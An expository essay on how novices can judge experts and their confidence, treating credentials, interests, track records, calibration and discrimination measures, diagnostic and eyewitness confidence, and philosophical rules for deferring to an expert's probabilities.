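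Suppose the patient thinks X is equally likely to be a good doctor, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. When X calls the lump benign, the patient's credence that it is benign should rise from 0.5 to 0.7. Y hasn't seen the scan but adopts the opinion of every good doctor and of only half the poor ones. If Y adopts X's opinion, the probability that X is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the patient's credence that the lump is benign rises to about 0.77.

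Goldman's condition holds in this example, since Y agrees with X 82% of the time when X is right and 58% of the time when X is wrong. So Coady's point is compatible with the derivation. But for evidence of independence, Goldman looked only at ways Y might have noticed that p was false, and Y could never have caught a mistake about this scan. Y's agreement is evidence about how good X is, so it would add nothing if the patient already knew that. A second follower who judges doctors by the same signs as Y would add less than Y did.

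Coady extends his defense to rumors. He argues that people tend not to repeat implausible ones, so a rumor that spreads is one that many people found plausible. Alexandra replies that people judge plausibility by what they already believe. Stories of Jews murdering Christian children spread widely among anti-Semites in medieval Europe, but this was no evidence that they were true. Workplace rumors, by contrast, tend to be accurate, because the listeners care about the truth, several of them know something relevant, and everyone knows who is unreliable.

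### Credentials

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts. A medical board certifies doctors when it judges that they have mastered the methods it considers fundamental and accept what it regards as the basic facts. A certificate therefore shows that established experts think the doctor is competent, and it is about as reliable as their judgment.

American courts have similarly relied on expert agreement. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test allowed scientific testimony only if the principle behind it was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court then replaced this test with four criteria, including general acceptance and peer review.

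If a whole field is mistaken about its abilities, its credentials will be misleading. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's argument that the expertise of mental health professionals is very much in doubt, despite their many qualifications. Even when a credential looks exoteric, an outsider may need expertise to judge its worth. Guerrero mentions sham institutions, professional ratings that call nearly everyone excellent, and people who use a qualification in one field to suggest expertise in a neighboring one.

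Credentials don't help much in long public disputes, because both sides usually have impressive ones. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who allied himself with the industry-backed campaigns to cast doubt on mainstream science. Asking someone else to assess the experts doesn't help much either, because people who disagree about the experts will probably disagree about whom to ask.

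### Interests and biases

Goldman thinks a novice is justified in trusting an unbiased expert more than one with a reason to mislead, if the novice knows nothing else that favors either. Interests also affect honest people. A witness whom defense lawyers regularly hire has a reputation to keep up, and may come to sincerely believe whatever helps the defense.

Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Among analyses sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs they already expected to do well, so the difference doesn't show that their analyses were wrong. But a novice who knows only that a company-sponsored analysis wasn't unfavorable has learned very little, because 95% of such analyses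 aren't. An unfavorable conclusion from the same source would be much more informative.

A bias is harder to detect when a whole field shares it. Researchers who compete with neighboring fields for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. The novice then can't find an unbiased expert in the field to compare them with, and agreement within the field is less reassuring than it looks.

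Guerrero thinks that Goldman and others understate this problem. In what he calls a strategic expertise context, both sides know that one is an expert and the other isn't, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. People are in this position when they talk to salespeople, lawyers, mechanics, politicians and often doctors. Disclosing interests helps only a little, because a car owner already knows that every mechanic earns money from repairs. Guerrero concludes that in such contexts nobody is justified in believing bare testimony by default. Burge's Acceptance Principle may be true, but it would apply much less often than its defenders suppose.

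One remedy is to change the expert's interests. A lawyer who is paid only if the client wins has a reason not to encourage a hopeless case. When people feared that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, China arranged for the airline officials responsible for fixing the problem to be in the air at midnight. As Guerrero notes, this works only if a novice can see whether the expert has succeeded and the reward depends on the right thing. Executives whose pay depends on the share price, for example, may commit fraud to raise it.

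### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past successes may be the novice's best evidence. But using this evidence seems to require novices to judge answers in a field they don't know. Goldman replies that a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (novices can judge it too) at another. In 2001, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone there will be able to tell. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a novice can conclude that this person knows something, without learning any astronomy.

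The same is true of repairs. A car owner who can't say what is wrong with the engine can hear whether it runs afterwards. An expert is unlikely to succeed by luck when there are many possible answers. A doctor is much less likely to pick an effective drug from tens of thousands by luck than to guess a coin toss correctly.

A few experts with good records can also vouch for others. If they train students, the students have probably acquired some of the same knowledge, and if they recommend colleagues, that is some evidence of the colleagues' expertise. Novices can therefore at least partly check the basis for trusting credentials and agreement among experts. Still, Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally get the records they need, since a juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses.

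Levy points out that success is often hard to see even when records exist. Working brakes show that a mechanic can replace brake pads, but not that the old pads needed replacing. Experts on public policy may also disagree about what counts as success. A lockdown may prevent deaths from an epidemic but harm health in other ways, including through the economy, and nobody knows exactly how large those effects are. One estimate attributes more than 250,000 additional cancer deaths in rich countries to the 2008 recession, but other evidence suggests that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions.

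A good record of answers doesn't show that an expert is honest either, so Guerrero would also look for a record of integrity. Warning signs include faking data, repeating refuted claims without answering the refutation, and claiming expertise in fields the person hasn't studied.

Huang's *Track Records* shows that even complete and accurate records can mislead a community. In her computer model, simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each tosses it once per round, and some reason from the results more accurately than others. They can all see how well the others have predicted past tosses. In one version, the scientists use these records to rank one another but form their opinions alone, and those with the best reputations soon tend to be those with the most accurate opinions.

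In another version, the scientists also move their opinions toward those of the people with the best records. Over 600 simulated runs, this made them less accurate on average and made reputation a much worse guide to accuracy. Early records depend largely on luck, so the lucky scientists influenced everyone else. By the time the records were long enough to be informative, the scientists' opinions had become so similar that it was hard to tell them apart by their predictions.

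Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to one another, and modestly when half of them chose whom to listen to at random. Huang's result is a reason to be careful about asking members of a profession whom they most respect, even if they know one another's records. This is less of a problem for a patient who can compare several doctors' past diagnoses directly, if there are enough diagnoses to compare.

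### Learning whom to consult

People often come to rely on a friend or colleague without adding up that person's successes. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, used real people's answers to simulate how such habits might form. In an earlier experiment, 376 Americans had judged how probable each of 1,200 general knowledge claims was, such as that the first handheld calculator was built before 1975. Half of the claims were true. Each participant was represented in the simulation by an agent that gave the same answers.

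Each agent has an urn that starts with one ball for every agent, including itself. In each round, the agent picks a claim at random and draws a ball to decide whom to consult. The program then reveals whether the claim is true and compares the two agents' answers by their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The agent then adds a ball to its urn, with the consulted agent's name if that agent did better and its own name otherwise.

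After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, the agents were consulting the better-informed among them much more often. The correlation between how often others consulted an agent and how often that agent was right across all 1,200 claims reached about 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. The agents also scored higher by following the answers of whichever agent did better in each comparison than they would have by relying only on themselves. When they all drew instead from a shared urn that combined their experiences, the group found its best members faster.

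Douven and Kriegeskorte stress that the agents never reason about anyone's reliability and keep no explicit record of it. But an urn does preserve past successes, and the agents can fill it only because they learn the truth from the program in every round. Their method therefore works where Goldman's fifth source works, and it wouldn't help a patient who never finds out whether a diagnosis was correct. The agents also never change their answers after consulting someone, so one agent's lucky mistakes can't spread through the group as they do in Huang's model.

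The method can favor people who are too sure of themselves. The correlation between how often others consulted an agent and the agent's average Brier score was only about −0.53, where −1 would be a perfect match. The rule for adding balls may partly explain why the match wasn't closer, because it counts who did better on each claim and ignores by how much. Suppose two people lean the same way on every claim and are right three times in four. One always says 100% or 0%, while the other says 75% or 25%. The bolder one scores better on three claims out of four, so an agent following this rule would learn to prefer that person, even though their average Brier score is worse (0.25 against about 0.19).

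### Whether novices should stop trying

Levy proposes that philosophers abandon the novice/expert problem. He agrees that people use Goldman's criteria and can gain knowledge by doing so, but he thinks the criteria only let people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will use credentials to decide which climate scientist to believe. Someone who thinks those universities are corrupt will look for dissenters with credentials from institutions they trust. Both may apply the criteria conscientiously, so the criteria can't explain why one ends up believing the right people.

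To do better, a novice would have to settle questions such as whether scientists defer to one another too much. Levy argues that this takes detailed knowledge of the field, because some deference is normal and its proper extent varies even between related specialties. He compares novices who try to settle such questions with epistemic trespassers, experts who pass judgment on fields outside their own. A virologist, for example, may be a poor judge of whether a lockdown does more good than harm. If experts are unreliable outside their own fields, novices have little reason to expect to do better.

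This is convincing for long public disputes in which one side works hard to look like experts. It is less convincing for the patient with two doctors, because nobody has set up fake medical institutions to mislead patients. It also doesn't apply to the eclipse, which people in Santa Fe can see without trusting any university. Levy says disputes with such clear records tend not to last, because people would already have used the records to settle them, but that is what should happen if track records work. Goldman calls his conclusions mixed and says novices' prospects are often daunting.

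Levy would rather improve the signals that people rely on, so that reliable sources become easier to find than charlatans. Guerrero proposes a public database, run by a neutral body, that would list experts' credentials, past successes and evidence of dishonesty. Courts and journalists could choose experts from it at random instead of picking those who suit them. They could also ask a hundred randomly chosen experts the same question to see whether one witness's opinion was unusual.

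### What the five sources reveal about confidence

Goldman doesn't include an expert's confidence among his five sources. He considers quick and smooth replies in a debate, but he doesn't ask how much more a novice should believe a doctor who says 90% than one who says 60%. Most of the sources help to show whether the doctor is an expert or whether the lump is benign, but they don't answer that question. Credentials, for instance, don't show how much a doctor's confidence should count if the examiners asked only for diagnoses and not how sure the candidates were.

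Evidence about a doctor's interests can suggest which way the doctor's stated confidence is likely to be wrong. A surgeon who earns more by operating has a reason to sound too sure that an operation is necessary. But the patient can't work out from this whether the surgeon's stated 90% confidence should count as 85% or 50%.

A track record could answer the question directly if it included how sure the doctor was each time. The patient needs to know how often the doctor is right after saying 90%, which an overall accuracy of 85% doesn't show. Another expert who has seen such a record could tell the patient what it shows. A biopsy makes the answer exoteric, since the patient can read the pathologist's report. But a clinic that biopsies only the lumps its doctors are worried about will have few results for lumps they called 90% likely to be benign, which are the results this patient needs.

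## When confidence is evidence: calibration and discrimination

Premise 3 is that when an expert like the doctor is confident, the expert usually has good reasons. Outsiders can seldom inspect those reasons, but they can count how often the expert is right. If a doctor is right much more often when confident than when unsure, the most likely explanation is that the doctor's confidence depends on how good the reasons are. Being right and having good reasons don't always go together, since Ramanujan was often right without having a proof, and a doctor with excellent reasons is sometimes wrong. But the patient mainly wants to know about the lump, so how often the doctor is right matters more than the reasons.

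### Bayes's theorem applied to confidence

Suppose an expert answers a yes-or-no question and says how sure they are. The listener already has some credence that the answer is right, based on the expert's general record. By Bayes's theorem, hearing the stated confidence should multiply the odds that the answer is right by

P(the expert states this confidence, given that the answer is right) / P(the expert states this confidence, given that the answer is wrong).

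High confidence supports the answer exactly when this likelihood ratio is above 1, meaning that the expert is more likely to express high confidence when right than when wrong. If the ratio is 1, the listener should ignore the confidence. If it is below 1, the confidence is a reason to believe the answer less. The last case can occur in practice. Roediger, Wixted and Desoto note in *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory* that confidence and accuracy can be negatively correlated in some circumstances.

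Suppose three experts each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 70 right. A states 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right, and states 50% on the other 50 and gets 25 right. B states 90% on every question. C gets the same questions right as A, but states 99% where A states 90%, and 80% where A states 50%.

A listener who knows only that each expert gets 70% right should start with odds of 7 to 3 that any given answer is right. Expert A states 90% confidence on 45 of the 70 right answers (64%) but on only 5 of the 30 wrong ones (17%). The ratio of these two rates, the likelihood ratio, is about 3.9, so when A says 90%, the listener's odds rise to 9 to 1, a credence of 90%. When A says 50%, the listener's credence falls to 50%.

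B says 90% for every answer, right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 70%. C says 99% exactly when A says 90%, so C's ratio is the same as A's, and C's "99%" should move the listener to 90%. In each case the listener's credence should match how often the expert has been right at that level of confidence. The listener uses the stated number only to find the relevant part of the expert's record, so C could say "very sure" and "fairly sure" instead, and a listener with the record would learn just as much.

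B shows that premise 3 is weaker than it seems. When B is confident, B is usually right, and may well have good reasons. But B is confident about everything, so B's confidence gives us no further reason to believe B's answer. Confidence is a reason in its own right only if the expert is right more often when confident than when not.

### Measures of confidence

Calibration is how closely an expert's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Discrimination is how consistently they are more confident when right than when wrong, whatever numbers they use. A is good at both, B is poor at both, and C discriminates as well as A but is badly calibrated.

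To calculate expected calibration error, a measure of calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten equal bins and an eleventh for claims of complete certainty. A's error is zero. B's is 0.20, because B says 90% and is right 70% of the time. C's gaps are 0.09 and 0.30, which average 0.195.

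The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. A's 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,125 of them and the same confidence in 850, so A's AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or 0.74. C's AUROC is the same, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values.

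The Brier score, which Douven and Kriegeskorte used to compare their simulated agents, depends on both calibration and discrimination. Here it is the average over all 100 answers, and a lower score is again better.

| Expert | Record | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | What the listener should believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: 45 of 50 right; 50%: 25 of 50 right | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 90% or 50% |
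| B | 90%: 70 of 100 right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 70% |
| C | 99%: 45 of 50 right; 80%: 25 of 50 right | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 90% or 50% |

We can split each Brier score into three parts. The first is 0.21, the score of someone who gets 70% right and says 70% every time. Miscalibration adds the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, which is 0 for A, 0.04 for B and about 0.05 for C. Discrimination subtracts the average squared gap between accuracy at each confidence level and overall accuracy, which is 0.04 for A and C and 0 for B.

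A listener with the record can correct poor calibration but not poor discrimination. If the listener reads C's 99% as 90% and C's 80% as 50%, the corrected numbers score 0.17, as good as A's. For B, the best correction is to read every 90% as 70%, which improves the score only to 0.21. B's stated confidence would then be perfectly calibrated but still wouldn't help the listener tell right answers from wrong ones.

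These corrections require a fairly long record, because ten cases barely distinguish a doctor who is right 90% of the time when she says she is 90% sure from one who is right 80% of the time when she says so. The first has a 39% chance of being right in exactly nine of ten such cases, and the second has a 27% chance.

### Weather forecasters and political experts

American weather forecasters are a standard example of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported results from routine and experimental forecasts of rain and of maximum and minimum temperatures. They concluded that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. In meteorology, "reliably" means that it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance.

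Good calibration alone would not make the forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could be well calibrated by saying 30% every morning, but nobody could use the forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, an analysis of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service, describes them as skillful and relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination.

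Political experts do much worse. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts over roughly two decades from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as more of something, less of it or no change. On average, the experts would have scored better by giving each future one chance in three. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain didn't happen.

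These experts' confidence was still informative, because an event they called certain was about five times as likely to happen as one they called impossible. A listener who took them at their word would have been badly misled, but could have learned something by treating "certain" as 75% and "impossible" as 15%.

### Doctors

In one online experiment, 118 American general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones. Their confidence would have given patients little warning that the diagnoses in the harder cases were nearly always wrong.

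This result is extreme, but the general pattern is common. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies of diagnostic confidence, 33 of which analyzed calibration. They found little evidence that doctors are well calibrated, whatever their experience. Some studies found overconfidence and others found underconfidence, including among trainees. More than half of the studies used written cases because researchers know the correct diagnosis for these, but doctors may behave differently with real patients. In one study, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

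The review also suggests that a doctor's confidence can be a poor guide because some things change it without changing accuracy. Doctors became more confident when researchers gave them extra information about a patient, even if it had no diagnostic value. When the patient history contained errors, both novices and experienced doctors tended to reach wrong diagnoses while staying fairly confident. But experienced doctors seem better at recognizing complicated cases and lowering their confidence accordingly, which is the kind of discrimination patients need.

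How much a doctor's confidence reveals also depends on the task. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* describes a European study in which doctors judged images of suspicious spots for facial melanoma, a skin cancer. Their high-confidence judgments were right between 75.9% and 79.9% of the time in all four groups, despite large differences in experience. A patient could therefore have trusted a confident judgment about equally, whichever group it came from.

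Confidence was less informative among dentists and dental students who assessed seven possible cases of oral cancer. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports that accuracy ranged from 35% to 70% across the cases, while average confidence ranged only from 6.1 to 7.2 out of 10. The case participants most often got wrong was not the one they were least confident about.

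### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported this pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect, in 1977. Some explain errors in confidence by motives, such as wanting to feel competent. Michael and colleagues, who found the same effect in language models, think the simplest explanation is regression to the mean. People are right less often on harder questions, but their confidence falls only as far as they notice the difficulty, so it stays closer to the average than their accuracy does.

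A gets 90% of the easier half of the 100 questions right and 50% of the harder half. Suppose another expert gives the same answers but can't tell which questions are hard, and honestly says 70% every time. This expert is perfectly calibrated over all 100 questions, but is 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half. If the expert could partly tell the halves apart, and said 80% on the easy questions and 60% on the hard ones, both gaps would shrink to 10 points. Imperfect discrimination produces the effect here, without any vanity or false modesty.

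No single figure for a profession's overconfidence will hold everywhere, because a study that uses hard cases will find more overconfidence than one that uses easy cases, even with the same doctors. The internists' average confidence was about 68% of the scale, but they were right in only about 31% of cases. Regression explains why the gap was wider for the harder cases. It explains the overall gap only if the cases were much harder than these doctors usually see, which is possible, since the researchers chose them to vary in difficulty.

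A patient whose own doctor was puzzled and referred them to a specialist probably has a harder case than the specialist's average patient. If the specialist claims 90% confidence, the patient should suspect that the true probability is lower, even if the specialist's 90% claims are right nine times in ten overall.

### Eyewitnesses on the first test and later ones

Researchers have studied eyewitness confidence in unusual detail. Eyewitnesses aren't experts, but jurors depend on them much as patients depend on doctors. In a typical experiment, participants watch a staged crime and then look at a lineup of one suspect and several fillers, who are known to be innocent. The suspect is the culprit in about half the lineups and an innocent person in the rest. Participants pick someone or nobody and say how sure they are.

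Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, combined 15 such experiments with adult witnesses, lineups designed to be fair, and confidence ratings taken soon after the choice. They counted only identifications of suspects, because the police already know that a witness who picks a filler is mistaken. Witnesses who were 90% to 100% confident were right 97.1% of the time on average. Those who were 0% to 20% confident were right 63.7% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

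Many American courts had come to distrust eyewitness confidence, partly because researchers had reported weak correlations between confidence and accuracy. In an influential 1995 review, the average correlation was 0.41 for witnesses who picked someone from the lineup. But a correlation can look weak even when confidence is very informative. The correlation between A's confidence and A's accuracy is only 0.44, although A is perfectly calibrated and the listener's confidence should vary between 50% and 90% depending on what A says.

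Real cases are harder to score because nobody knows for certain who is guilty. In a study of 348 lineups from the Houston police robbery division, highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers, so if witnesses picked an innocent suspect about as often as any one filler, roughly three of the 72 suspects were innocent. That would make highly confident identifications of a suspect about 96% accurate. A statistical model of the same data gave an estimate of 97%, and about 50% for witnesses with low confidence.

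These figures depend on how the police run the lineup. If the suspect stands out, witnesses can confidently identify an innocent person. In one experiment, the innocent suspect's photo was an altered photo of the culprit, and confident witnesses were right only about 70% of the time. The officer running the lineup also shouldn't know who the suspect is, because they might accidentally influence the witness.

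The probability that an identified suspect is guilty also depends on the share of suspects in lineups who are guilty. In the 15 experiments, a confident identification had a likelihood ratio of about 33, and an unconfident one about 1.8. If 35% of suspects in lineups are guilty, as the model estimated for Houston, a confident identification makes guilt about 95% likely and an unconfident one about 49%. If the police put people in lineups on little more than a hunch and only 10% are guilty, the figures fall to about 79% and 16%. A doctor's record needs the same adjustment when the doctor moves from a screening clinic, where nearly all lumps are benign, to a cancer hospital, where many are malignant.

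Confidence expressed later is less reliable. Jennifer Thompson took nearly five minutes to pick Ronald Cotton's photo from a lineup, and then said, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her, and by the trial in 1985 she was sure that he had raped her. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Wixted and Wells cite the legal scholar Brandon Garrett's review of similar exonerations, in which every mistaken witness was highly confident at trial, but most had been unsure at first.

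Besides encouragement, repeated testing can also raise a witness's confidence. Wixted, Wells and colleagues (2021) point out in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* that a lineup leaves the witness with a memory of the faces in it, so the suspect looks more familiar the next time, even if innocent. They recommend against testing the same witness on the same suspect twice, including in the courtroom. A juror who hears a witness say "I'm certain" should therefore ask how certain the witness was in the first test.

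### What feedback contributes

Weather forecasters who say there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow find out within a day whether it rained. If it rains on only half of such days, they can start saying 50%. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, give a theoretical reason why this feedback matters. People who know the outcomes of all their previous forecasts should always expect to be well calibrated, but those who don't should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. A doctor who has misunderstood one kind of shadow may misread every scan that contains it, and without feedback the errors could continue for years.

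Doctors often don't find out whether they were right. A patient may recover without treatment or go to another hospital, and a doctor who hears nothing may assume the diagnosis was correct. Political experts may wait years for an outcome, and can then argue about whether a vaguely worded prediction came true.

Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, tested how feedback affects calibration. They recruited 125 Dutch medical interns, of whom 116 finished, and asked them to diagnose 20 chest X-rays. They told one group whether each answer was right, gave another the correct diagnosis with an explanation, and gave a third no feedback. All the interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

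| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Accuracy on the next ten | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% |
| Correct diagnosis with explanation | 68% | 64% |

Feedback almost closed the gap between confidence and accuracy, mainly because the interns became more accurate; their confidence didn't fall. Staal and colleagues also measured how closely interns' accuracy followed their confidence, using R², which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. It rose from 0.05 without feedback to 0.12 with simple feedback and 0.19 with explanations. Even 0.19 is low, and R² measures something closer to discrimination than to calibration, because it would still be 1 if every intern's confidence were exactly 20 points too high. Feedback didn't improve the match between confidence and accuracy on difficult X-rays, but the test included only two.

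Calibration training may not carry over to new kinds of question. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people who had learned to use probabilities well on one task improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. A radiologist who is well calibrated about lumps may not be so about recovery times.

Feedback helps when it teaches experts how often they have been right. But telling a witness "good, that's our suspect" raises the witness's confidence without making the identification more accurate. Such feedback does harm when a witness hears it before saying how sure they are, or when people later rely on the inflated confidence.

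### Trusting an expert whose calibration is unknown

Patients usually know much less than this. Suppose a listener knows that an expert gets 70% of questions like this one right, but doesn't know whether the expert's confidence resembles A's or B's. If the expert claims to be 90% confident in an answer, the expert's accuracy alone gives the listener good reason to be about 70% confident in it. To be 90% confident, the listener would also need reason to think that the expert is well calibrated, and skill in a field doesn't guarantee that.

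A listener who doesn't know whether an expert is like A or B can still give the stated confidence some weight. Suppose the two seem equally likely at first. An expert like B always says 90%, while one like A says it only half the time, so hearing "90%" makes it twice as likely that the expert is like B. The listener's credence should then be 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.7, or about 77%. If the listener had started out 90% sure that the expert was like A, it should be about 86%. What people know about a profession can help them judge which kind of expert they are hearing. They should take a weather forecaster's stated probability nearly at face value, while a doctor's confidence about a difficult case should move the patient's estimate only a little from how often doctors get such cases right.

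Doubt can be more informative than confidence. If the same expert says 50%, the listener can rule out B's pattern and should lower their own confidence to 50%. An expert who could have sounded sure but didn't has usually noticed a problem, though this doesn't apply to someone who always hedges. Wixted and Wells similarly treat low confidence in a first identification as a warning sign however well the police ran the lineup, but they consider high confidence trustworthy only if the police ran it properly.

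The listener can also learn something without finding out whether any answer was right. Suppose the listener starts with even odds between A's pattern and B's, and A would be unsure on about half the questions. If the expert says 90% on five questions in a row, B's pattern becomes 32 times as likely as A's, and the listener should be about 71% confident in each answer. So the patient could ask how sure the doctor is about several things, such as the diagnosis, the cause and the likely recovery time. If the doctor is 90% sure of all of them, the patient has reason to discount the number. If the doctor's confidence varies, it may vary with the truth, though the variation alone doesn't show that it does.

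## Adopting an expert's probability as your own

A patient with no record of the doctor's past claims still has to decide what to do with the number 90%. The simplest policy is to copy it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats his local weather forecaster this way. If her probability for rain is 60%, so is his, and the same goes for anything else about the weather. He calls this treating an adviser as an expert. Let P be your credences, P′ the credences that the adviser may turn out to have, and H any claim in the adviser's field. You treat the adviser as an expert if

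P(H, given that the adviser has P′) = P′(H).

The rule concerns the adviser's credence, so we assume for now that the doctor reports it honestly. Following the rule also means expecting the adviser to be perfectly calibrated. A listener who knew the records of the three experts in the last section could follow it for A, who was right on 90% of the questions where A said 90%, but not for B or C.

Elga points out that copying someone's credence means deferring both to their information and to their judgment. If the forecaster is drunk, she may have all the data and still misread it. She may also be sober but lack something you know. Suppose you have secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain, and she, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. You shouldn't copy her 5%, but you shouldn't ignore her knowledge of the weather either. Elga's answer is to believe what she would believe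 if she knew about the seeding. He calls this treating her as a guru. If X is your extra information, the rule is

P(H, given that the adviser has P′) = P′(H, given X).

A forecaster may not know, as you do, that the clouds have been seeded. If she thinks that seeding on a day like this would make rain 30% likely, you should be 30% confident of rain. You can't learn this from her forecast alone, so you would have to ask her. Likewise, a patient who knows that a lump has grown since the scan should tell the doctor instead of guessing how the doctor's 90% estimate would change.

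The Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, applies the expert rule to your own future self. Philosophers now use "Reflection" for the whole family of such rules. Like the expert rule, the principle has exceptions. For example, someone who expects to be drunk at midnight, and confident of driving well, shouldn't adopt that confidence now.

Elga thinks real experts and gurus are rare, because the rules require you to follow the adviser whatever they say. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude she was crazy. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, since you might be wrong about who the perfect advisers are.

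### Experts who doubt themselves

Suppose you want to defer on every question to the expert, meaning the better of two radiologists, Bob and Carol, but you don't know which of them is better. Bob thinks there is a 0.8 probability that he is the expert and a 0.2 probability that Carol is.

Suppose that Bob is the expert. Reflection requires you to adopt all his credences on that supposition, including his credence of 0.8 that he is the expert. But the laws of probability require your credence that Bob is the expert, given that he is, to be 1, so you can't satisfy both.

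In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call experts like Bob modest. They think it obvious that modest experts can deserve deference, and conclude that Reflection is too strong. The contradiction is less serious for a patient who defers to Bob only about the lump, because that patient never has to adopt Bob's opinion of himself.

New Reflection, a popular repair, is the rule that you should adopt the credences the expert would have after learning that they were the expert. This is like the guru rule, with the expert's identity as the extra information. Bob would then be certain that he was the expert, so the contradiction disappears.

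Dorst and colleagues object that New Reflection is too permissive. Suppose Bob and Carol are each 0.8 sure that the other is the expert, while you think each is equally likely to be. If they learned who the expert is, they would be certain of it, and so would you, so you satisfy New Reflection. But whichever of them is the expert thinks it is probably the other. If you let the expert bet for you on who the expert is, you are certain to lose.

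### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues instead say that you defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you would rather have it made with the expert's credences than with your own. This assumes that the decision is made to serve your goals, so it doesn't address the risk that a surgeon would choose whatever pays the surgeon best.

They show that this preference is equivalent to a rule they call Total Trust. If you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. In symbols, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

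E(X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is your estimate, the average of the possible values weighted by how probable you think they are. The rule covers claims too, because we can treat a claim as a quantity that is 1 if true and 0 if false. Your estimate of it is then your credence. Levinstein and Spencer (2024) apply the same rule to objective chances, which many philosophers also think our credences should follow.

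The words "at least" allow for modest experts, who are unsure that they are the expert. If you learn who the expert is, you may know something the expert doesn't, and so be more confident than the expert. Suppose, using numbers from an example by Dorst and colleagues, that Bob is again 0.8 sure that he is the expert, Carol is 0.9 sure that she is, and you are undecided. If you learn that the expert is at least 0.9 sure that it is Carol, the expert must be Carol, so your credence rises to 1. Reflection would have required exactly 0.9, but Total Trust allows 1. Likewise, if you learn that the expert is at least 0.8 sure that it is Bob, your credence that it is Bob rises to 1.

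You have good reason to let this expert decide. Suppose you win $1 for correctly naming the expert and lose $1 otherwise. With a credence of 0.5, you can expect only to break even. The expert, whoever it is, has a credence of 0.9 or 0.8 in the truth, and so will name the right person.

Total Trust allows only some kinds of self-doubt. Dorst and colleagues prove that each candidate's credences must be a weighted average of the credences that candidate would have on learning that they were the expert and the other candidates' credences. Your own credences must also be an average of the candidates'. Bob's 0.2 for Carol meets the first condition. If he learned that he was the expert, he would give her 0, while she gives herself 0.9, and 7/9 × 0 + 2/9 × 0.9 = 0.2. In the case where each favored the other, Bob's 0.8 for Carol fails that condition, because he would have given her 0 on learning that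 he was the expert, she gave herself only 0.2, and no average of 0 and 0.2 can reach 0.8.

### Why trust, decisions and accuracy go together

A simple bet shows why Total Trust is equivalent to handing over decisions. A ticket pays $1 if it rains, and a forecaster would buy it whenever her credence in rain is at least its price. If you totally trust her, then on the days she buys, your credence in rain is also at least the price, so you expect to break even or better. On the days she refuses, your credence is below the price, so you wouldn't want the ticket. You therefore expect her choices to be at least as good as always buying or never buying.

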